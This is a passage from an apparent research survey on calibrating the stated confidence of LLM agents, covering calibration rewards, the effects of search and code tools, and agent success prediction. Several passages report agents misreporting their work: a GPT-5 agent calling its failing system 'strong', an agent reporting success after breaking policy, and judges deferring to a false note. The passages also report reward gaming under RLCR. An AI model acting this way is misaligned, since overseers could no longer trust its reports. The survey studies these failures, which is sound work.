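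CREDO also builds in some hedging. Like DCPO, it trains toward a mixture of the attempt's own result and the success rate for the question. For example, a model might be able to tell that one attempt has a 90% chance of being right, on a question it usually gets right half the time. With an equal mixture and eight attempts per question, it would do best to report about 73%. The mixture makes training steadier but pulls confidence toward the difficulty of the question and away from the merits of the particular answer.

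Fan and colleagues repeated the mathematics comparison with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and CREDO's advantage in calibration grew with size. This is weak evidence about much larger models. The tests of RLCR, ConfTuner, CalibSFT, RL-ARC and CREDO all trained models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A calibration reward might help a larger model more because the model has more information about its own errors, or it might help little because the model already expresses that information well.

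## Do tool results make an agent's confidence more accurate?

Most of the models in the experiments so far had no way to check an answer before stating their confidence in it. An agent can check by calling tools, such as a search that returns pages or a program that prints a number or crashes. Some tool results reduce misplaced confidence, but others leave agents surer of wrong answers. If agents adjusted their confidence correctly to these results, developers might not need to score it separately.

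### Search and code push confidence in opposite directions

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They compared the model without a tool, with a tool but no training in its use, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. That training did not score the confidence the model stated. Their measure was mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

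$$\text{MCIP} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{wrong}}|}\sum_{i \in D_{\text{wrong}}} q_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the stated confidence and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three conditions. Because the questions are the same in every condition, MCIP can't change merely because a better agent fails only harder questions.

The table gives accuracy and then MCIP.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained |
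|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it used code. Training pushed confidence further in the direction the tool alone had moved it. So rewarding correct answers doesn't always raise stated confidence, at least when the model can run code.

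Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool provides. A faulty program often crashes or reports a type error, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search returns pages whether or not they answer the question, and many of those pages share words with the question. The agent may then trust its answer more because it found something, or simply because it searched. Xuan and colleagues call search an evidence tool and the interpreter a verification tool, and they expect other tools to fall somewhere between the two.

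### Limits of the comparison

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. It covers one model with 3 billion parameters. Every search question is factual and every coding question is mathematical, so the difference could come from the subject rather than the tool. Separating the two would require giving the same questions to agents with different tools. The untrained model also used the interpreter badly, since its accuracy fell on all three mathematics sets. Its confidence may have dropped because its programs kept failing, which fits the explanation but is little evidence about models that program well.

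MCIP is also an incomplete measure of calibration because it ignores correct answers. A perfectly calibrated model with 60% confidence in every answer has an MCIP of 0.6, and a model can lower its MCIP by reporting lower confidence on every answer. On Natural Questions, the trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528. Without search, the model was right only 15.5% of the time. If its confidence was about 0.88 on all questions, as it was on the questions both got wrong, its ECE was about 0.72. Search probably improved the model's overall calibration, because accuracy rose much more than confidence did.

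The code agent remained very badly calibrated after training, with an ECE of 0.692 and an AUROC of 0.489 (no better than chance) on AIME 2024. Running code had lowered its confidence without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, come closer to isolating the effect of search results. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models, keeping the questions fixed and changing only the passages that the models read. Each question came with a passage that supported the right answer, either alone or with two more passages that were irrelevant, were related but unhelpful, or supported a wrong answer.

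Irrelevant and merely related passages raised the models' average confidence. Passages that contradicted the right answer hurt calibration most, because the models made more mistakes while their confidence stayed about the same. ECE rose by 31.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 35.1% for a reasoning model built on Llama. Noisy evidence can therefore cause overconfidence even when the type of task stays the same. However, the models with added noise read three passages instead of one, so the extra text may explain some of the rise in confidence.

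Search harms calibration only in some cases. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped with questions on macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful in politics and in science and technology. It cites *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) as evidence that search can improve calibration. In that paper, a search-augmented system reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 48.7% for reasoning models. But the task was to judge how confident experts are in scientific claims, which is different from knowing whether one's own answer is right, and a search may simply find the experts' published view.

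### A reward that keeps right answers ahead

Since tool results did not correct the search agent's confidence, Xuan and colleagues added a reward for it. They started from RLCR, the reward of Damani and colleagues that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. Under RLCR, a right answer with zero confidence and a wrong answer with zero confidence both earn 0. The margin-separated calibration reward (MSCR) removes this tie. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one,

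$$R = a\left[1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)\right] - (1-a)\,\beta_2\, q^2$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are positive weights. A right answer earns between 1 and $1+\beta_1$, and a wrong one between $-\beta_2$ and 0. Even the least confident right answer therefore beats the most honest wrong one by a full point.

If both weights equal $\beta$, an agent with success probability $p$ expects

$$p + \beta\left[p^2 - (q-p)^2\right]$$

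This is the correctness-only reward plus $\beta$ times the RLCR reward, so the best confidence to state is still $q = p$. The added $p$ matters most on hard questions. With $\beta = 1$, an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success expects 0.11, against 0.01 under RLCR and 0 for giving up. Unequal weights break the guarantee of honesty, because the best confidence to state becomes

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}$$

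If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, for example, an agent with an even chance of being right does best to say 33%.

The researchers trained three models with GRPO to search a local copy of Wikipedia, using questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. They also tested the models on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model are typical.

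| Reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, SimpleQA-verified | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| RLCR, squared error weighted by 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

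RLCR has by far the best calibration scores, but the model trained with it lost about half of its correct answers on Natural Questions. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as gaming of the reward. In theory, RLCR is safe from this problem, and accuracy fell only slightly when Damani and colleagues used it to train a model on HotpotQA without tools. The collapse therefore suggests that RLCR's incentive to attempt hard questions can be weak in practice. MSCR kept accuracy close to or above that of correctness-only training on all three models. On SimpleQA-verified, it lowered ECE to between 0.106 and 0.192 and raised AUROC for every model, so it did more than lower confidence on all answers.

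The margin may matter less than the balance between correctness and calibration. Weighting the squared error by 1/3 also gives every right answer a reward at least 2/3 higher than that of any wrong answer. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1/2$, MSCR is exactly 1.5 times that reward. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, which cancels the factor of 1.5, so the two rewards would train the model the same way, apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers.

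On the two datasets used in training, all three MSCR models had Brier scores above 0.25, the score a model would get by always stating 50% confidence. Their Brier scores were almost identical to their ECEs, which suggests most of their stated confidences were close to 0 or 100%. The models seem to have learned to recognize some of their failures while staying nearly certain about the rest.

MSCR also lowered the ECE of the mathematics agent, which used the interpreter, from 0.692 to 0.573 on AIME 2024 and from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. In both settings, the outcomes were already known and the agent already learned from its own attempts. MSCR changed the reward so that it scored confidence.

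### Estimates before, during and after coding

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied larger models on more realistic work, without training them. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent must fix problems in existing software, usually by changing several files. One agent wrote the fix, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance that it would pass the tests. Some estimates were made before the work started and others after it ended. The reviewing agent could read the code but not run it.

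The table gives the average estimate and then AUROC.

| Model | Tasks solved | Before starting | After finishing | After, with bug-finding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but after seeing its finished fixes it estimated its chance of success at 77%. For all three models, estimates made before starting separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made in a standard review of the finished fix. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. For example, GPT's AUROC before starting has a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.75. Even so, seeing the finished fix didn't give the models a large advantage.

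Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible fix distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the exact name of a setting in the underlying software was uncertain. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a tidy-looking fix, but the fix failed.

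The bug-finding prompt is meant to counter this. It has the reviewer look for edge cases, gaps and other ways the code could fail before estimating the chance of success, rather than judge whether the fix is correct. On a task in a library catalogue, another fix failed. It was a one-line change that looked sensible, and a standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%.

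The prompt lowered ECE for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when only a quarter to a third of tasks succeed, any drop in confidence helps, so the researchers compared the drop on failed fixes with the drop on successful ones. GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on failed fixes (0.12) as on successful ones (0.11), so it had only become less confident overall. Gemini's fell by 0.18 on failed fixes and 0.05 on successful ones, and Claude's by 0.16 and 0.08. Those two reviewers apparently found real faults, although neither difference is statistically significant. The closer search took more steps and raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

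Estimates made during the work show the same problem. When Claude judged partly finished attempts, its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell about as much for attempts that later succeeded as for those that failed, and AUROC declined from 0.62 to 0.52. Stopping every attempt in which Claude lost confidence would have ended many that were going to succeed. With either prompt, none of the average estimates from before or after the work had a Brier score below 0.25.

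### Confidence that grows with each step

Reviewers in that study couldn't run the code, so the study doesn't show what happens when an agent sees its own tool results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software repairs. Ten model configurations from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of these estimates, not its success.

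All the models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC improved over the first steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved AUROC at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. After submitting their work, several of them judged it better when asked to reflect on it once more.

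Most of the OpenAI models got better at separating successes from failures, so tool results can carry usable information. But only four of the ten configurations had a significantly higher AUROC at the end than after the first call. Training in long reasoning didn't help with this, which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to encourage models to notice and correct their mistakes.

Whether confidence drifts up or down seems to depend on who makes the estimate. Claude Sonnet became more confident while doing the work itself, whereas Claude Opus became less confident when reviewing unfinished work by another copy. But Opus also had harder tasks and instructions to look for signs of confusion. In both studies, the later changes in confidence poorly predicted whether the attempt would succeed.

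### Learning from past failures in the prompt

Besides test results on its current work, an agent could learn from how its earlier tasks ended. Barkan and colleagues offered an agent nine contracts in a row, each for a short Python program. Before accepting or declining each contract, the agent stated its chance of success. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for a faulty one. The prompt included all its earlier contracts, estimates, programs and results, along with advice to be more careful after a failure.

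The researchers chose the tasks so that each agent could solve half of them. An agent that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract. They ran 512 series per model and switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve the problem before estimating.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 adjusted most, and their profits rose substantially. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, which is the right rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

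Even the successful models learned mostly to be cautious. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, and every model still predicted success more than half the time after nine contracts. Profits rose because models accepted fewer contracts, and since they were risk-averse, a small drop in confidence was enough to cause this. Their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were inaccurate.

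Nine results may be too few, especially since an agent learns nothing about a contract it declines. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger record. Its method, XCONF, stores each finished task with the model's confidence, the outcome and a short lesson that the model writes once it knows the outcome. For a new task, XCONF finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model was similarly confident and calculates their success rate. The model also reads these records, names any recurring mistake and states its confidence again. The final estimate is the average of the success rate and the restated confidence.

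If a model says 90% on a kind of task it gets right 60% of the time, the number is corrected directly from the record, even if the model would not have drawn that conclusion from the examples itself. In tests on nine benchmarks, three of them with agents, XCONF's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its ECE was much lower. When agents held back the 10% of results they were least confident about, the success rate of the rest rose by up to 8.7 percentage points.

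*REHEARSE* (2025) also keeps feedback in the prompt, as scores for the model's earlier confidence reports, and lowered ECE by up to 0.727. Neither REHEARSE nor XCONF updates the model's weights. XCONF uses the model's own attempts and their known outcomes, two of the features that separate traces from static text. Records from another model usually worked nearly as well, except where the two models made different mistakes. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when they trained one model to predict another's results.

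### When a result works as feedback

A tool result should change an agent's confidence only as far as it would be more likely after right work than after wrong work. Suppose an agent thinks its program has a 60% chance of being correct, and that the visible tests pass 95% of correct programs and 70% of faulty ones. After a pass, its confidence should be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.70} \approx 0.67$$

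Search results often justify an even smaller change. If a search finds a page that seems to support the agent's answer for 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, finding such a page should raise confidence only from 60% to 61%. An agent that jumps to 95% in either case has treated weak evidence as confirmation. A crash is more useful because correct programs seldom crash, and this part of Xuan and colleagues' account applies to any tool.

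A check can also be reliable but test the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that operated business software by writing code. Wrong field names and malformed requests caused errors, which the agent could fix. The software returned no error when the agent broke company policy or made a poor business decision, and the agent almost always reported success. Its tools had checked that the code ran, which was only part of the task.

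Sometimes an agent sees a clear sign of failure and carries on anyway. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a run in which an agent based on GPT-5 tried to improve a reinforcement learning method by training a generator to produce extra practice data. The log showed at every checkpoint that the generator had produced none. With returns near zero, the agent wrote that they "should improve substantially". About 2,000 messages later it described its system as being in a "strong state", although the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for an existing method. The agent made each of these statements after changing the code or launching a job, not after testing whether the change had worked.

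In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of failure under controlled conditions. They gave AI judges tools for checking another agent's work, along with a false note about the work from a supposed authority. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's otherwise correct verdicts, even though the judge gathered decisive evidence. Some judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Others invented support for it or stopped checking at the first sign that it was true.

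How often this happens may depend heavily on the model. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports no detectable confirmation bias in Claude Opus 5 but an effect of 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol. Results from older or smaller agents may therefore not carry over to current ones, which could be more or less biased.

When failure is easy to see, asking an agent how confident it is can be enough to get an accurate answer. Zhang and colleagues left two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld and WebShop, out of their main comparison because models could already recognise their failures there without a record of past results. Software repair is harder because the decisive tests are hidden until the agent submits its work. A developer can still save the test results and use them to train the agent's confidence for later tasks.

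## Training agents on recorded attempts and their final outcomes

An agent working through a long task must repeatedly decide whether to carry on, check its work or hand over to a person. To decide well, it needs to know how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. This is more useful than knowing whether its latest step was correct, which often has no clear answer because many routes can lead to the same goal.

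Without special training, agents are bad at estimating their chance of success. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that halfway through long tasks, agents' average stated confidence was 77%, but their success rate was 31%. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65%, and their expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, ran the most direct test so far of whether training on attempts with known results can fix this.

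### One label for every step

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts to find a mug and put it on a desk. In four attempts it happens to open the right cupboard first, and three of those succeed. In the other six it opens the wrong cupboard first, and one succeeds. Each attempt ends with a single label, 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the training procedure copies it to every step.

Before any cupboard is open, all ten attempts look the same, and four of them carry the label 1. The confidence with the lowest average squared error at that point is therefore 0.4. Once the agent has looked inside, the best values are 0.75 after the right cupboard and 0.17 after the wrong one. Nobody has to judge the individual steps. In general, the target at step $t$ is

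$$c_t = P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

where $Y$ is the final result and $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and seen so far.

In the example, 0.75 in four attempts and 0.17 in six average out to 0.4, the starting value. The same holds for any calibrated agent:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{t+1} \mid h_t] = c_t$$

An agent's confidence can rise in one attempt and fall in another, but if the agent can expect to be more confident after its next step, it should be more confident already. The Claude Sonnet agents that Barkan and colleagues tested broke this rule, because their confidence rose even on tasks they later failed.

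Copying an attempt's outcome label to each of its steps makes the labels noisy, because a sensible step gets a 0 if a later mistake ruins the attempt. It takes many attempts to average out the noise, since a thousand steps from fifty attempts contain only fifty independent results. Long attempts also count for more than short ones because they contribute more steps. In one of Hathidara's tests, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so its failed attempts must have been about four times as long on average as its successful ones.

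### Offline training on recorded traces

Hathidara used three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online store). The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step it wrote an action and then its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

For the offline arm, Hathidara recorded the untrained model attempting each game once and cut the recordings into steps, keeping about a thousand per environment. The model then read each record up to a given step and wrote eight versions of the next action and confidence. In the standard reward, reproducing the recorded action earned 0.5, writing the confidence in the right format earned 0.2, and accurate confidence earned up to 0.3, based on its squared error against the recorded result. The model never acted in the environment during this training.

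The table gives AUROC for predicting the final result from a single step of new recordings.

| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Written confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for both | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
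| Token entropy, untrained | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

Training raised AUROC considerably in all three environments. Among the 10% of steps with the highest confidence, the success rate was about 4.3 times the average, compared with between 1.1 and 1.6 times before training. But a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Successful attempts end early, while failed ones tend to run on, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. An agent is right to lower its confidence for that reason, but this evidence comes too late to save much work.

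After Hathidara removed the part of the trained model's confidence that step number and length could explain, AUROC remained well above chance. The same adjustment left the untrained model's AUROC near chance, between 0.48 and 0.53, so training had added information beyond how long the attempt had lasted.

Much of that information may have been in the model already. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so it is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Before any training, entropy predicted success better than the model's written confidence in every environment. In ALFWorld, it also predicted success better than the written confidence did after training. As with the mathematics models that Fan and colleagues studied, training seems to have worked partly by making the written confidence reflect information the model already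 had.

The untrained scores in the table are also too low because the untrained model often failed to write its confidence in the required format, and Hathidara counted every missing number as 50%. On the steps where the model wrote a valid number, its AUROC was 0.610 in ALFWorld and 0.619 in TextWorld.

The same problem affects an otherwise useful control. On WebShop, Hathidara trained a control model without the confidence term and six models with different versions of it. The six reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, against 0.56 for the control. In the offline reward, the recorded result enters only through the confidence term, so the control learned from the same traces with no outcome attached. It is the closest thing in this literature to a test of whether outcome labels help. But the control wrote a valid number only 56% of the time, while the other six always did. The comparison also can't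 separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of scoring confidence, because removing the term removes both.

The choice of score had little effect on the ranking. Absolute error, which is not a proper score, gave an AUROC of 0.839, and squared error gave 0.864. An improper score can distort confidence levels without changing their order. The reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more. With another version of the reward, GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68 in two runs, while RLOO, which compares each sample with the average of the others in its group, reached 0.80 and 0.88. All the WebShop results are imprecise because the held-out recordings in the main test contained only about twenty successful steps.

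### Online training on new attempts

In the online arm, the agent learned from attempts it made during training. In each of 120 rounds, it made six attempts at each of four ALFWorld tasks, with up to 30 steps per attempt. The advantage of a step, which sets how strongly training reinforces it, was

$$A = (Y - \bar{Y}) + (r - \bar{r})$$

where $Y$ is the result of the attempt, $r$ is mainly the score for the confidence stated at that step, and the bars denote averages over the group of six. The first bracket is the same for every step of an attempt, and it is zero if all six attempts fail. The second still rewards lower confidence in that case, beginning with the first step.

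A control agent got the first bracket and a reward for formatting, but no score for its confidence. It also made its own attempts and learned from their results, so comparing it with the other agents isolates the effect of scoring confidence. It is a cleaner control than the offline one, because the untrained model already wrote a valid number 98% of the time.

The four scored agents differed in two ways. "Balanced" versions gave the successes in a group the same total weight as the failures. Each agent also received a small extra reward, either for staying near 50% or for stating confidences that differed from the group's average.

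| Training | Attempts that succeeded | AUROC, first three steps | ECE, all steps | Success rate, most confident 10% of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.689 | 0.419 | 49% |
| Control, confidence not scored | 18.8% | 0.708 | 0.429 | 47% |
| Squared error, near 50% | 19.4% | 0.761 | 0.115 | 56% |
| Balanced, near 50% | 19.7% | 0.765 | 0.114 | 61% |
| Squared error, spread out | 18.9% | 0.790 | 0.054 | 64% |
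| Balanced, spread out | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.053 | 66% |

Scoring confidence reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the control's ECE didn't improve. This supports the third position, that training must reward a model's stated confidence as well as its results. However, it is a limited test of the second position. None of the agents became noticeably better at the tasks, so the reward for success had little visible effect on anything, including confidence.

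Most of the improvement in ECE came from lower average confidence, as Hathidara acknowledges. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the roughly 5% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Across the agents, that share ranged from 4.6% to 5.7%, so always giving that share as the confidence would have produced Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054. The scored agents' Brier scores covered the same range, so over all steps their forecasts were about as accurate as a constant forecast.

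On the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better than constant forecasts would have. Their Brier scores were 0.137 to 0.157, compared with 0.151 to 0.162 for constant forecasts and 0.229 for the agents before training. Their AUROC also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Step number is almost no help in predicting outcomes that early, so the agents had learned more than to state lower probabilities.

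The extra reward for staying near 50% probably made calibration worse. It added $0.4\,c(1-c)$ to the squared-error score, so the best confidence to state was no longer the true chance of success $p$ but

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

An agent certain to fail would do best to state a confidence of 14%. The first scored agent in the table ended with a mean confidence of 16%, so its remaining overconfidence may come mostly from this term. Hathidara didn't train any online agent on the squared error alone.

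Each online result comes from a single training run, and the effect at larger scale is uncertain. With a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. A live test on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attempts.

### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent's confidence can predict failure because it is lower on hard tasks or because it drops when the current attempt is going wrong. The first effect helps a developer decide which tasks to assign to the agent, but deciding when to interrupt an attempt requires the second. An ordinary AUROC measures both effects together.

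*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software repairs that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a forecaster predicts a 90% chance of success for every attempt at the first task and 10% for every attempt at the second, without looking at the attempts. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. The forecaster ranks 81 of them correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within each task, though, every attempt gets the same prediction, so the AUROC is 0.5.

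To measure the second ability alone, researchers compare successful and failed attempts at the same task. If $M$ is the set of tasks with at least one of each,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{s \in M} \text{AUROC}_s$$

Hathidara computed this for the ALFWorld agents alongside a between-task version, which replaces each confidence with the average for its task.

| AUROC | Untrained | Control | Confidence scored |
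|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step only | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Between tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within tasks, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |

The clearest gain is on the first step. With random sampling switched off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% confidence on the first step of all 64 tasks. The scored agents had learned to tell some hard tasks from easy ones before receiving any response from the environment. Hathidara attributes this to groups in which all six attempts had the same result, because these groups push confidence in the same direction from the first step onward.

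By the third step, the untrained agent already ranked tasks well, and only one of the four scored agents did significantly better. Training also didn't help with choosing tasks. If a developer had kept only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate would have been 36% with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the scored ones. Training mostly let the agent estimate a task's difficulty a step or two sooner.

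None of the scored agents became detectably better at telling which attempts at a task would succeed. Hathidara had chosen this in advance as the main test. The test was weak because only 7 to 13 tasks had mixed results both before and after training. One scored agent showed a significant advantage of 0.127 over the control, but that figure comes from five tasks.

In TextWorld, the trained agent's within-task AUROC on matched tasks was 0.265 higher than the untrained agent's on the first step and 0.070 higher over the first three steps, but the difference disappeared over the whole attempt. The absolute scores suggest that the trained agent still couldn't tell which attempts at a task would succeed. Over the first three steps, within-task AUROC was 0.476 for the untrained agent, 0.506 for the trained one and 0.517 for the control. All three are close to chance, and the control did at least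 as well even though its training didn't score its confidence. Hathidara doesn't credit the gain to calibration training. Training also raised the TextWorld agent's success rate from 15% to 26%, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Other work has also found it hard to predict early whether a particular attempt will succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined large public collections of repeated attempts, mostly at programming tasks. An ordinary AUROC compares pairs of failed and successful attempts, and more than 99.93% of these pairs came from different tasks or different models. A forecaster that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945, higher than many published failure detectors. When the researchers compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, detectors that used the early part of an attempt scored 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance.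 The signal was stronger later in the attempt and for weaker agents.

They also estimated that, with a fixed token budget, stopping doubtful attempts early helped only when the detector's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Allocating the budget by task difficulty worked better than early stopping alone. For now, an agent's early confidence is more useful for deciding whether to assign a task elsewhere than for deciding whether to abandon an attempt in progress.

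Early steps may contain little to learn from. In the mug example, no amount of training would let the agent predict which cupboard was empty. But a training method can still focus on the right comparison. *Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates an attempt's chance of success by comparing it with a small set of other attempts at the same task with known results. GRPO already produces such sets because it makes several attempts at each task. A set in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed doesn't help with this estimate, although it does help an agent learn which tasks are hard.

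### A separate predictor that reads the trace

The agent doesn't have to produce the estimate itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a separate predictor on finished traces and their outcomes and left the agent unchanged. Their method, HTC, reduces a trace to 48 numbers, nearly all calculated from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. A logistic regression then turns them into a chance of success:

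$$c = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$$

Here $x$ holds the 48 features, $w$ their weights and $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The predictor has so few parameters that a few hundred traces are enough to train it. With 100 to 400 traces, its errors were lower and varied less than those of neural networks trained on the same data. A "reduced" version drops features that contribute little.

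The table shows the four families of features and how well each predicted success alone, on 3,446 traces from seven sets of questions.

| Features | Number | What they measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 19 | How token confidence changes, mostly between steps | 0.794 |
| Position | 14 | Token confidence at the first and last steps | 0.823 |
| Stability | 10 | How much token confidence varies within a step | 0.828 |
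| Structure | 5 | Number of steps and tokens per step | 0.783 |
| All | 48 | | 0.843 |

Five measures of length came within 0.06 of the full set of measures, as step number and length did in the offline experiment. The combined AUROC of 0.843 is also higher than HTC's on any of the seven sets of questions separately (0.62 to 0.82), so part of the combined score must come from telling easy sets from hard ones.

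On individual sets, the reduced version beat the agent's written confidence on every measure. The agents could search the web and run Python code, and a second model judged whether their final answers were right. Each cell gives ECE, then Brier score, then AUROC.

| Questions | Written confidence | Last-step token confidence, rescaled | HTC, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 / 0.196 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.178 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.140 / 0.752 |
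| GPQA | 0.454 / 0.523 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.258 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.213 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 / 0.531 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.278 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.090 / 0.644 |

The gains in AUROC on SimpleQA and GPQA show that the trace contains information that the last step lacks. The large gain in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, is less impressive. HTC's Brier score of 0.09 there suggests that the agent was right only about one time in ten, and always saying 10% would give the same score. The rescaled baseline probably couldn't go that low, because temperature scaling in its usual form moves a confidence of 0.9 toward 0.5 but never below it. The constant $b$ lets HTC learn any base rate.

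Learning a base rate also limits how well the predictor transfers. Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained reduced predictors on one set of questions, tested them on another, and compared them with predictors trained on the same kind of question as the test set.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, direct | ECE, transferred | AUROC, direct | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
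| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
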